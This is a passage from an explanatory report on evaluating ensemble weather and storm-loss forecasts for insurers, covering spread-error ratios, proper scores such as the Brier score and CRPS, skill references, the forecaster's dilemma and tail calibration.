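| Each member run separately | 21 | 0.44 |
| Members and neighbouring points | 21 | 0.41 |

Averaging the weather before calculating losses made the loss forecast worse than using a single forecast. For output, the spread-error ratio was about 0.5 with the 11 members and 0.7 with all 275 forecasts, so even the larger ensemble had only about half the variance needed to match the errors.

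The shortfall arose partly because Molinder and colleagues left out damage uncertainty. The icing model has several poorly known settings, and they had fitted the relation between ice and lost output by hand to two months of data from one wind farm, then used it for all three. But the ensemble's ratio was already only about 0.6 for temperature, wind and humidity, so much of the shortfall must have come from the weather forecasts.

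At one wind farm, for example, a weather front arrived at the same time in every member. The global ensemble that supplied the regional model's boundary conditions had very similar pressure patterns in all its members, and each regional member started with the same small-scale detail. When the turbines lost a lot of output again around 8 January, the forecast showed no loss. The neighbourhood method added a little cloud water to some forecasts, but not enough to form much ice.

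The ratios are probably somewhat too low because Molinder and colleagues didn't subtract observation error. They had at most two icing events, too few to test whether any of the differences were statistically significant. The evidence that the ensemble was too narrow is fairly strong, since the ratios were low for both the weather and output, but the exact values could easily differ in another winter.

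### Ensembles that pass the test and are still wrong

Even with unlimited data, an ensemble can have a ratio of 1 and be unreliable. Dirkson and Buehner prove this by working out what the test measures when the members don't match the truth. Let σₓ² be the variance of a member over all the days in the record and σᵧ² the variance of the truth. Let Cₓₓ be the covariance between two members and Cₓᵧ the covariance between a member and the truth. The expected difference between the two sides of the identity, spread minus error, is then

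(σₓ² − σᵧ²) − 2(Cₓₓ − Cₓᵧ) − (bias)².

In a reliable ensemble, each of the three terms is zero. The test only checks that they add up to zero, so nonzero terms can cancel. For example, a biased ensemble can pass if inflated spread offsets the bias, and an unbiased ensemble can pass if the first two terms offset each other.

Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of two such ensembles, both with 50 members and no bias. The last row of the table follows from their settings.

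| | Exaggerated ensemble | Muted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the truth | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of each member | 4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance between members | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Covariance between member and truth | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean ensemble variance | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average truth when the ensemble mean is 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Both ensembles also had flat rank histograms, and the reliability part of their CRPS was close to zero, its perfect value. Dirkson and Buehner found the exaggerated kind of ensemble in Canadian temperature forecasts. The muted ensemble would be more dangerous for an insurer. When its mean is 1.5 above normal, the truth averages almost two spreads above that mean, so it would underestimate nearly every severe storm while passing the standard tests. Reliability diagrams showed both faults, most clearly for an event that happens 5% of the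 time.

A spread that matches the error can also be wrong. Dirkson and Buehner give a formula for correcting an ensemble by rescaling its mean and its members' distances from the mean. The formula cuts the exaggerated ensemble's spread from 0.84 to about 0.15. The correction always reduced the spread when the spread exceeded the error, and sometimes when the spread was smaller, as in the earlier example of exaggerated swings. A ratio of spread to error below 1 is therefore not a sufficient reason to widen an ensemble.

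One proposal is to replace the ratio of spread to error with three separate comparisons at each place and lead time. The forecaster compares the long-run means of the forecasts and the truth, their long-run variances, and the correlation between members with the correlation between members and truth. Keeping the comparisons separate prevents errors from cancelling, but it still describes the distributions only by their means, variances and correlations. That is reasonable for temperature, and perhaps for gusts, but not for losses that are zero on most days. For losses, reliability diagrams at a few thresholds are a better check.

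### The right spread at each place, the wrong pattern between places

Even if every site has a good ratio or a flat rank histogram, the total over many sites can have the wrong spread. In the sea-level experiment described earlier, Howard and Barnes drew 500 members for each of 184 starting weeks between 2022 and 2025 and compared them with 500 draws from past years for the same week of the year.

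Howard and Barnes's result depended on which joint score they used. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several places at once, gave the model positive skill at the shorter lead times and hardly changed when they destroyed the pattern between places by shuffling. The variogram score showed the poor joint pattern at every lead time. The largest deficit was for Atlantic City and the southern tip of Manhattan, where sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. They think the model overstated the dependence between the two places.

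In their 40-variable toy atmosphere, they also adjusted a physical ensemble, which solves the true equations, until its average spread matched the diffusion model's. They then divided each ensemble's joint skill by its local skill, so that a value of 1 means no gap. The physical ensemble scored 0.91 and the diffusion model 0.75, so matching the spread did not produce equally good patterns. An ensemble made by running a single-forecast neural network from many slightly disturbed starts scored between 0.42 and 0.58.

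The toy comparison gives the physical ensemble an advantage, because that ensemble used the same equations that generated the truth. It is also an odd test of whether a model samples the right distribution. The toy atmosphere has no randomness and the diffusion model received its exact starting state, so the correct forecast has no spread. The model's spread came from its imperfect approximation of the equations, not from the uncertainty caused by observing an atmosphere imperfectly. A simple linear regression had the same gap, so the cause is probably not specific to diffusion models. The sea-level result is more relevant to insurers.

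### How many members

Molinder and colleagues chose ten disturbed members because an earlier study of rainfall forecasts had found that eight to ten give at least 90% of an ensemble's possible benefit. That finding doesn't hold for losses, though it may hold for average skill. The table below shows how much an ensemble's results would vary by chance if the ten losses in the example storm were the true distribution and the members were drawn from it at random. The last two columns hold for any loss distribution.

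| Members | Standard error of the mean loss | Chance that no member reaches the 1-in-100 loss | Standard error of a 1% probability, relative to its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 90% | 315% |
| 51 | 30% | 60% | 139% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.7% | 44% |
| 7,424 | 2% | practically 0 | 12% |

With 51 members, the standard error is 0.8 metres per second, or 3%, for the mean gust and 30% for the mean loss. Reducing the standard error of the mean loss to 10% takes about 460 members. Estimating a 1% probability with a standard error of 20% of its value takes about 2,500.

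Percentile formulas can hide how little information an ensemble provides. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) notes that the 95th percentile of a four-member ensemble, calculated in the usual way, lies 85% of the way from the second-highest member to the highest. The same formula puts the 99th percentile of 51 members halfway between the top two.

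Even with damage uncertainty included, the estimated chance of a large loss still depends on the strongest members. In the ten-member example, the chance of losing more than 100 million euros was 1.5%, but it falls to 0.03% without the strongest member.

AI models are fast enough to run much larger ensembles. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran a 15-day forecast with 7,424 members from each day of summer 2023. They trained 29 copies of a neural network separately and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states. Each ensemble took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors. They chose the size because, for a normal distribution, about 7,000 members are needed to include an event four standard deviations from the mean. They checked beforehand that the spread-error ratio was close to 1 at ten days, because sampling the tail more finely doesn't help if the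 distribution is wrong.

A later analysis, *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), compared this ensemble with ECMWF's 50 members. About 5.8% of the observed temperatures on land fell outside the range of the 50 members, and only 0.6% fell outside the range of the 7,424. Most of that improvement comes from the ensemble's size. With perfect calibration, 3.9% of outcomes (2 in 51) would fall outside the range of 50 members, so ECMWF's ensemble was moderately too narrow or biased. About 0.03% would fall outside the range of 7,424 members. The AI ensemble's rate was roughly 20 times that, so its extreme tail was wrong even though its spread-error ratio looked good.

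The usual alternative to running more members is to fit an extreme-value distribution to a small ensemble and extrapolate. Risser and colleagues did this with the highest temperature that each of the 50 members reached over the summer. The 95% interval for the 99.9th percentile was about 3°C wide on average, and more than 10°C in some places. Across 30% of the world's land, the AI ensemble's extremes lay outside the extrapolated range. The two ensembles come from different models, so part of that disagreement may not be due to ensemble size.

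Ensemble members that take little compute to produce are not necessarily good. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) perturbed the starting states in four ways to make 50-member ensembles from three AI models that each produce a single forecast. Simple random noise worked about as well as the more complex method that Mahesh and colleagues use. The choice of model mattered much more, and none of these ensembles matched ECMWF's physical ensemble or an AI model trained to produce an ensemble.

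Adding members also doesn't remove errors that all the members share. Mahesh and colleagues trained all their networks on ERA5, the reanalysis that underestimates strong Atlantic winds, and saved mean wind speeds but not gusts. In the ten-member example, a gust bias of 2 metres per second shifts the mean loss by more than the 30% sampling error of a 51-member ensemble. The bias would be just as large with 7,424 members.

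## Scores and skill scores for loss forecasts

Calibration tests can reveal a forecast's faults, but they can't determine which of two forecasts is better. The uninformative forecaster passes all of them, while a much sharper forecast with a slight bias fails. To compare forecasts, forecasters give each one a numerical penalty once the loss is known, average the penalties over many days, and prefer the forecast with the lowest average.

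### Why honest probabilities score best

Under some penalties, forecasters do better on average by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a loss above 10 million euros is 12%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the loss occurs and 0 if not. Forecasting 12% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 0% gives 0.12. Under this penalty, the forecaster does best by forecasting 0% whenever they believe the chance is below one half.

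The Brier score removes the temptation by squaring the difference. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if p = q. If the true chance is 12%, the honest forecast of 12% has an expected score of 0.106, compared with 0.120 for a forecast of 0% and 0.138 for a forecast of 30%.

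Statisticians call a score proper if it has this property for any distribution. In the notation of Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, if the outcome Y follows the distribution G, a proper score S satisfies

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)]

for every other forecast F. Propriety protects the true distribution, but two proper scores can still disagree about two imperfect forecasts. As Raeth and Ludwig, in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, explain, every proper score matches the costs of some decision-maker, who may not resemble the insurer.

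### The Brier score and the CRPS

Over n days with forecast probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ, the Brier score is

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

It judges one threshold at a time. The CRPS judges the whole distribution. For a forecast distribution F and a recorded loss y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the loss is at most x. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, and it is proper because each of them is. Its unit is that of the loss, here millions of euros.

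For an ensemble with members x₁, …, x_M, the integral equals

CRPS = (1/M) × Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) × ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the mean distance of the members from the recorded loss. The second is half the mean distance between members, counting every pair in both orders and each member with itself. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by placing all the members at the median. For a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the absolute error.

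In the ten-member storm, half the mean distance between members is 6.51 million euros. If the recorded loss is 1.25 million, the members are on average 7.98 million away from it, so the ensemble's score is 7.98 − 6.51 = 1.47 million. The table compares the ensemble with the single forecast of 1.25 million, the loss at the mean gust. Its figures are in millions of euros, and the last row treats the ten members as equally likely outcomes.

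| Recorded loss | Ensemble's CRPS | Single forecast's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 5.12 | 2.84 | 3.87 |
| 13.31 | 7.75 | 12.06 |
| 58.32 | 43.76 | 57.07 |
| Average over all ten | 6.51 | 7.98 |

The single forecast scores better in seven of the ten cases but has the worse average, because the ensemble scores much better when the loss is large. An insurer comparing the two after one storm would probably pick the worse forecast. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test of a score difference, divides the mean difference by its standard error. The mean difference would reach twice its standard error after about 33 independent storms like this one.

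The single forecast of 1.25 million also has an advantage, because average absolute error is smallest at the median and half the ensemble members give losses below 1.25 million. No other single number has a lower average score. A single forecast of 8.05 million scores 11.11, even though it is the correct expected loss. An insurer that needs only the expected loss, for example to set a price, should compare single forecasts by squared error, which on average is smallest at the mean.

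### The logarithmic score as a second opinion

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS can reward a forecast that gave the actual outcome zero probability. For example, if a storm will either hit or miss, a forecast might give equal chances to losses of 0 and 100 million. Its CRPS is 25 million whether the actual loss is 0, 50 or 100 million, even though it gave a loss of 50 million no chance.

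The paper recommends always including the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This score also did better on small samples when Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 1,000 forecasts and outcomes for several competing forecast distributions. Only the logarithmic score ranked the distributions in the same order as with a million cases, while the CRPS ranked the true distribution third in one of the two experiments.

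The logarithmic score is hard to use for losses, though. A raw ensemble has no density, and a forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score, as one of the solar flare forecasts compared in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) did. A loss forecast that includes damage uncertainty mostly avoids both problems, because it has a probability of zero loss and a smooth density above zero. Forecasters could then report both scores and look at the individual storms if the scores disagree.

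### Correcting for ensemble size

The ordinary CRPS of an ensemble depends on the number of members as well as their quality. If M members are independent draws from the true distribution, their expected score is (1 + 1/M) times that of the true distribution. The score of 6.51 million above applies if the ten members are the whole true distribution. Ten random draws from it would score 7.16 million on average, and their skill against the single forecast would fall from 18% to 10%. With 51 draws, the skill would be 17%.

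Small ensembles can also get better ordinary scores by being too narrow. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the extreme case of a one-member ensemble that forecasts yes or no for an event with a probability of one quarter. A member drawn from the true distribution has an expected Brier score of 3/8, while one that always forecasts no has a better expected score of 1/4. For a normally distributed outcome, the ordinary CRPS is lowest when the members come from a distribution with 38% of the true standard deviation for two members, 63% for four and 79% for eight.

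The fair CRPS removes this incentive by averaging only over pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/M) × Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) × ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The expected value of a fair score is the same for any ensemble of two or more members, and it is lowest when the members come from the true distribution. For the Brier score, if k of the M members exceed the threshold, the fair version subtracts k(M − k) / (M²(M − 1)). When 6 of 51 members forecast a large loss and none occurs, the Brier score is 0.0138 and the fair version is 0.0118.

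Fairness depends on the members being independent draws from one distribution. Ferro shows that for some kinds of dependence the only fair scores ignore the forecast, which makes them useless. *WeatherNext 3* reports the ordinary CRPS partly for this reason, since the model's members come from more than one trained network, and partly because the ordinary score describes the forecast users receive.

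An insurer choosing between two finished products should use the ordinary score. The fair score suits questions such as whether a model tested with 11 members would be worth running with 51.

If a forecaster represents damage uncertainty by drawing 200 losses from each of 51 weather members, the resulting 10,200 losses aren't independent, because each group of 200 shares the same weather. Using M = 10,200 in the fair formula would barely correct for having only 51 members. The forecaster should average the distances only over pairs of losses from different members, which makes the full correction.

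### Skill depends on the reference

A CRPS of 6.51 million euros means little alone. The skill score relates it to the score of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (mean score of the forecast) / (mean score of the reference).

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes a skill score as the share of the possible gain in accuracy that the forecast achieves. The ensemble's skill against the single forecast is 1 − 6.51/7.98, or 18%. Against a single forecast of the expected loss, it is 41%.

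The forecaster should average the scores over all storms before dividing. The single forecast scores exactly 0 when the loss is 1.25 million, so dividing storm by storm and then averaging would give a skill of minus infinity. Even the ratio of average scores is not strictly proper, because the outcomes also affect the denominator, but this matters little over a long record.

In an invented year of 360 days, losses exceed 1 million euros on 36 days, all in the 180-day winter half-year. A single loss-model run on the ensemble's mean weather predicts such a loss on 40 winter days and is right on 24. The weather service issues storm warnings on the same 40 days. The insurer's loss forecast has a Brier score of 0.050.

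| Reference forecast | Brier score of the reference | Skill of the loss forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run frequency: 10% every day | 0.090 | 44% |
| Frequency by season: 20% in winter, 0% in summer | 0.080 | 38% |
| Yes or no from the run on the mean weather | 0.078 | 36% |
| Weather warning: 60% after a warning, 8.6% on other winter days, 0% in summer | 0.057 | 12.5% |

The last reference contains no impact model and only replaces each warning with the frequency of losses after such warnings. An insurer that already receives the warnings should look at the 12.5%, because that is what the loss forecast adds. A developer can correctly report 44%, but most of that figure comes from knowing that storms happen in winter and that the weather service can forecast them.

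If a forecaster calculates the reference's long-run frequency from the same days used for scoring, the reference is already fitted to those outcomes and scores slightly too well. Over a short record, this can hide a forecast's real skill.

### Pooling places and seasons

Suppose an exposed coastal district has losses on 30% of days and a sheltered inland one on 2%. A forecaster with no weather information who issues those same percentages every day gets an average Brier score of 0.115. Issuing the pooled frequency of 16% for both districts scores 0.134. Relative to the pooled frequency, the forecaster has an apparent skill of 15%, which comes entirely from the difference in loss frequency between the districts.

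*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrated this effect with two imaginary islands where forecasting the weather is impossible. Each island's forecasts were random draws from its own climate. The pooled skill was zero when the two climates were the same and rose steadily as they became more different.

They also found the problem in real rain forecasts for the United States, using 25 winters of data and the equitable threat score, which measures how well yes-or-no forecasts match events after allowing for hits expected by chance. Pooling all the grid points gave a score of 0.415. Grouping points with similar rain frequencies, scoring each group and averaging the results gave about 0.28. Their evidence is from weather forecasts, but the problem is probably worse for loss forecasts, because loss frequencies depend on buildings and deductibles as well as climate.

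One remedy is to give every district and season its own reference. Another is to change the event, for example from a loss above 1 million euros to a loss above the level that each district exceeds on 5% of its days. Hamill and Juras also suggest checking that the reference climate gets a skill of zero when it is scored as a forecast.

One district can dominate an average of the districts' skill scores. If nine districts have a skill of 30% and a tenth, where losses almost never occur, has minus 400%, the average is minus 13%. The tenth district's errors may be negligible in absolute terms, but dividing by a reference score close to zero gives a huge number. It is safer to sum the forecast's scores and the local references' scores over all districts, then calculate the skill from the two totals. Districts with uncertain losses then count for more, which is usually what an insurer wants.

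Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that one model can have higher skill than another in every season but lower skill when the seasons are pooled, an instance of Simpson's paradox. This cannot happen with mean proper scores over the same days, because a model with the lower mean score in every season must also have the lower mean over the year.

### Euros, loss ratios and logarithms

The CRPS in euros grows with the size of the losses. In the ten-member storm, the outcome of 58.32 million accounts for 67% of the ensemble's total score over the ten cases. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, a study of COVID-19 forecasts, that the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast with a normal distribution is the standard deviation divided by √π.

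Suppose a storm's expected loss is 10 million euros in a rich district and 1 million in a poor one, with a standard deviation of half the mean in both. The expected scores are 2.82 and 0.28 million euros. If a new impact model improves the rich district's score by 5% and worsens the poor district's by 30%, the average score in euros improves by about 2%. If the two percentage changes are instead averaged with equal weight, the result is a worsening of 12.5%.

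Dividing the loss by the insured value gives a loss ratio, which removes the effect of a district's wealth, but the most severe storms still dominate the score. Scoring the logarithm of the loss reduces their influence too, because it measures errors in percentage terms, as the RMSLE does when fitting a damage curve.

| Scale | Question it answers | What dominates the average |
|---|---|---|
| Euros | How far out are the forecasts in money? | The largest storms and richest districts |
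| Loss ratio | How well do they predict damage per euro insured? | The most severe storms, in any district |
| Logarithm | How far out are they in percentage terms? | No single storm, if the offset is sensible |

The offset is the amount a forecaster adds to every loss before taking logarithms. With an offset of 1 million euros, the largest outcome's share of the ensemble's total score falls from 67% to 34%, and the ensemble's skill against the single forecast rises from 18% to 33%.

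A small offset gives days with trivial losses too much weight. If a forecaster predicts no loss and the loss is 40,000 euros, the error is 0.04 with an offset of 1 million euros but 3.7 with an offset of 1,000 euros. The second error is almost as large as the error of 3.8 for predicting 1.25 million euros when the loss is 58.32 million. In Bosse and colleagues' data, a very small offset likewise gave the smallest countries the most weight.

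They also suggest choosing the scale by how errors grow with the expected value. If errors grow in proportion to it, taking logarithms makes the scores comparable. If the variance grows in proportion to it, as it does for independent random counts, taking square roots makes them comparable. Square roots probably suit fault counts on quiet days better, and logarithms probably suit total losses in big storms better, because errors in the gusts and the damage curve dominate there. To check, a forecaster can plot the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the forecast loss. A slope near 1 supports using logarithms, and a slope near 0.5 supports using square roots. For COVID-19 cases and deaths, the slopes were between 0.83 and 0.89.

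The choice of scale can change which forecast scores best. Bosse and colleagues found that seven COVID-19 models, compared over many countries and dates, ranked differently on the two scales, although the combined forecast came first on both. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* gives an example with two forecasts of wind speed. When the observed wind was between 11.5 and 11.9 metres per second, one forecast had the better CRPS for wind speed and the other had the better CRPS for its cube, which is roughly proportional to wind power. The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores doesn't change under a smooth one-to-one transformation like this.

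An insurer interested in the portfolio's total loss should score that total in euros, because a 50 million euro loss that the forecast misses still costs the insurer 50 million euros. Someone improving the impact model will learn more from scoring the logarithm of losses, since every storm then provides evidence about the damage relation. It makes sense to report both scores. Forecasters who care mainly about extreme losses can also weight the CRPS towards them while keeping it proper.

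### Transformations that break a score

Forecasters can safely transform the forecast and the recorded loss in the same way before scoring if they fix the transformation in advance. For example, they can divide both by the insured value, but not by the recorded loss to get a percentage error, because that loss isn't known until after the event.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give a formula for the forecast that gets the best expected score when a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. Its density is proportional to the true density times the weight. Dividing the CRPS by the recorded loss therefore favours forecasts that put too much probability on small losses. For a lognormal loss whose standard deviation equals its mean, as in the earlier damage example, the forecaster gets the best expected score by halving every loss in the true distribution.

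Taking the logarithm of the scores instead of the logarithm of the losses is also improper. A single exact forecast then gets a score of minus infinity, which outweighs any number of bad misses. Bosse and colleagues found in a simulation that overconfident forecasts scored best.

If an insurer applies deductibles to both the forecast and the recorded damage and scores the resulting payments, the score stays proper. But two forecasts that differ only below the deductible receive the same value, so the score is a poor guide to the quality of the damage curve.

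### Splitting a score into its parts

Two forecasts can have the same score for different reasons. If a forecast takes only a few distinct probabilities, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Let nₖ be the number of days with forecast pₖ, oₖ the frequency of losses on those days, and ō the frequency over all n days. Then

BS = (1/n) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

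The first part is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which measures how much the actual frequency of losses differs between days with different forecasts. Greater discrimination lowers the score. The third is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which no forecaster can influence. The table splits the scores from the invented year into these parts, and the split for the loss forecast is assumed.

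| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency by season | 0.080 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Yes or no from the mean weather | 0.078 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| Weather warning as a frequency | 0.057 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.090 |
| Loss forecast | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.090 |

The yes-or-no forecast scores about the same as the seasonal frequency, but it contains much more information. Its discrimination is almost as good as the weather warning's, and it scores worse than the warning almost entirely because it gives only probabilities of 0 or 1. Removing the loss forecast's calibration error would lower its score to 0.042 and raise its skill relative to the weather warning from 12.5% to about 27%. A statistical correction can remove calibration error, but improving discrimination requires better information about the weather or the buildings.

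The CRPS splits in the same way, but forecasters disagree about how to measure the parts. The general method is to recalibrate the forecasts using the recorded outcomes. The resulting improvement in the score is the calibration error, and the recalibrated forecasts' advantage over the long-run distribution is the discrimination.

Recalibration is difficult because forecast distributions almost never repeat, so grouping identical ones puts each day in its own group and attributes the whole score to calibration error. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) instead assume only that when one forecast distribution is higher than another at every quantile, its recalibrated version should not be lower than the other's.

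They compared several methods on one-day ensemble forecasts of rain at Frankfurt Airport. The CRPS was 0.75 and the uncertainty 1.21, so the skill against the long-run distribution was 38% whichever method was used. Their method gave a calibration error of 0.34, methods that treat each threshold or quantile separately gave 0.16 to 0.18, and Hans Hersbach's older method, which is popular for ensembles, gave 0.08. Hersbach's method essentially measures how far the rank histogram is from flat, so it can also miss errors that cancel in the histogram. That may be why the exaggerated and muted ensembles in Dirkson and Buehner's simulations had an almost perfect reliability component.

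The calibration error tends to look too large when there are few storms, because recalibration uses the same outcomes that it is then scored on. In the earlier example of five days with forecasts from 5% to 60%, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.13, but an insurer could not expect a similar gain on the next five days.

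## Judging forecasts of rare, large losses

Checking an insurer's forecasts of ruinous losses can take decades, compared with a winter or two for small losses, because the storms that cause them are rare and each one counts as roughly one piece of evidence.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster often gives a 10% chance of a loss above 10 million euros, but such losses follow 20% of the time. The forecaster wants an 80% chance of detecting the error and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the forecasts are in fact calibrated. With p for the forecast probability and q for the true frequency, the number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

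n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)².

The test needs about 85 forecasts of a 10% chance of a large loss. If the forecasts were calibrated, eight or nine large losses would follow them, and the test rejects calibration at 14 or more. An insurer that issues such a forecast six times a winter needs 14 winters to collect 85, and the weather service will have upgraded its ensemble several times by then. Telling a true frequency of 2% from a forecast of 1% takes nearly 1,000 forecasts.

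Counting districts instead of storms helps little. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, 100 districts hit by one storm give about as much information as three independent districts, so the insurer would still need about 26 storms.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a storm that cost 58 million euros, an insurer's board may well ask which forecaster had warned of it. Judging forecasts this way favours whoever always predicts disaster, even though it seems sensible. The table scores three forecasts of the ten-member storm, treating its ten losses as equally likely, with figures in millions of euros.

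| Forecast | CRPS over all ten losses | CRPS over the two losses above 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-member ensemble | 6.51 | 25.8 |
| Single forecast of 1.25 | 7.98 | 34.6 |
| Single forecast of 58.32 | 50.3 | 22.5 |

The forecast of 58.32 million is absurd as a routine prediction, yet it has the best score on the large losses. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that it also affects forecasts of whole distributions. In the paper's simulation, a perfect forecaster knows each day's true distribution, while an "extremist" knows it too but always shifts it upwards by 2.5 units. Over all days, the extremist's CRPS is 2.05, against 0.46 for the perfect forecaster. On the 5% of days with the highest outcomes, the extremist scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

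The extremist wins there because extreme outcomes are usually partly bad luck. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean is on average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecaster's mean is on average 2 too low, so even an ideal forecast seems to get worse as events get more extreme.

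Scoring forecasts only on days when the loss exceeds a threshold gives every other day a weight of zero. This makes the score improper, as dividing it by the recorded loss does. When only those days count, forecasters do best by putting all the probability above the threshold every day. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem for a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only when the strawberries run out by midday.

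Lerch and colleagues also found the effect in forecasts of US inflation. When they looked only at the quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

The dilemma has also affected the debate about AI weather models. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, that the shortfall grew with the margin by which the record was broken, and that ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast did better. But each AI model they tested makes a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even a perfect forecast of the average would show the same growing shortfall on days selected because a record was broken. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues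 found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that the high-resolution forecast is above the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases on such days. It therefore has smaller errors on records, but it isn't necessarily better over all days.

### Weighting the loss scale instead of the days

The remedy is to keep every day and give more weight to the part of the loss scale that matters. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

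twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where the weight w(x) is usually 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it. The forecaster fixes the threshold in advance, so the weight doesn't depend on what happened and the score stays proper. A reinsurance contract that starts to pay at 10 million euros would be a good reason to set r there.

The score is easy to calculate because it equals the ordinary CRPS after every forecast or recorded loss below r has been raised to r. With r set to 10 million, eight members of the ten-member storm ensemble become 10 million and the other two stay at 13.31 and 58.32 million. The average scores over the ten possible losses are 4.58 million for the ensemble, 5.16 million for the single forecast of 1.25 million, and 43.2 million for the forecast that always predicts disaster.

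Van Velthoven and colleagues also split the average score into the part from days when the threshold was passed and the part from the other days. Here, 4.11 of the ensemble's 4.58 comes from the two large losses, and 0.47 comes from false alarms on the other eight days. The single forecast has no false alarms but gets 5.16 from the large losses. The split is safe to use as long as the forecaster ranks forecasts by the total.

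An alternative is to weight the quantiles of the forecast, such as by scoring only its top tenth. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), this is generally less useful because it emphasises part of the forecast distribution instead of particular outcomes. On a calm day, for example, the top tenth of an insurer's forecast may contain no damage.

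The threshold-weighted score is the same for two forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so it should accompany the ordinary CRPS. It can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, because it covers a smaller range of losses, so a lower value at a higher threshold does not mean the forecast is better. The score is informative only when compared with another forecast's score at the same threshold.

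The wrong forecast can also get the better score when no large loss occurs. Suppose every storm has a 1% chance of costing more than 100 million euros. One forecaster always gives that 1%, and another always gives zero. There is a 60% chance that 50 storms pass without such a loss, and the second forecaster then has the better score. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, their test increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too light.

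They also found that weighting did little to help a test identify the better forecast, and that the unweighted logarithmic score often did as well or better. Weighting therefore focuses the comparison on the losses an insurer cares about but doesn't make up for a short record.

No choice of score removes this difficulty entirely. A forecaster could mix the true distribution with a one in 10,000 chance of absurd losses. The extreme tail would be completely wrong, but the average score would hardly change. An earlier proof showed that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) builds on that proof and shows that using several scores together doesn't help.

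### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues therefore check the tail directly, with one test for how often large losses occur and another for how large they are. For a threshold t, the occurrence ratio is

(number of losses above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of a loss above t).

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave too little chance of passing the threshold. The second test uses only the days with a loss y above t and calculates

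[F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

which should be uniform between 0 and 1. This is the conditional PIT used earlier for days with a loss, with the threshold moved up from zero. A forecast is tail calibrated if both tests hold as the threshold gets very high.

Each test misses errors that the other catches. If a forecast gives every large loss a tenth of its true probability but has the right proportions between them, it passes the size test, but its occurrence ratio is 10. If a forecast has the right overall frequency of large losses but puts them on the wrong days, its occurrence ratio is 1, but the recorded losses are far too large for the distributions forecast for those days. The uninformative forecaster from the first section passes both tests, so Allen and colleagues suggest repeating them in groups defined by what the forecaster knew.

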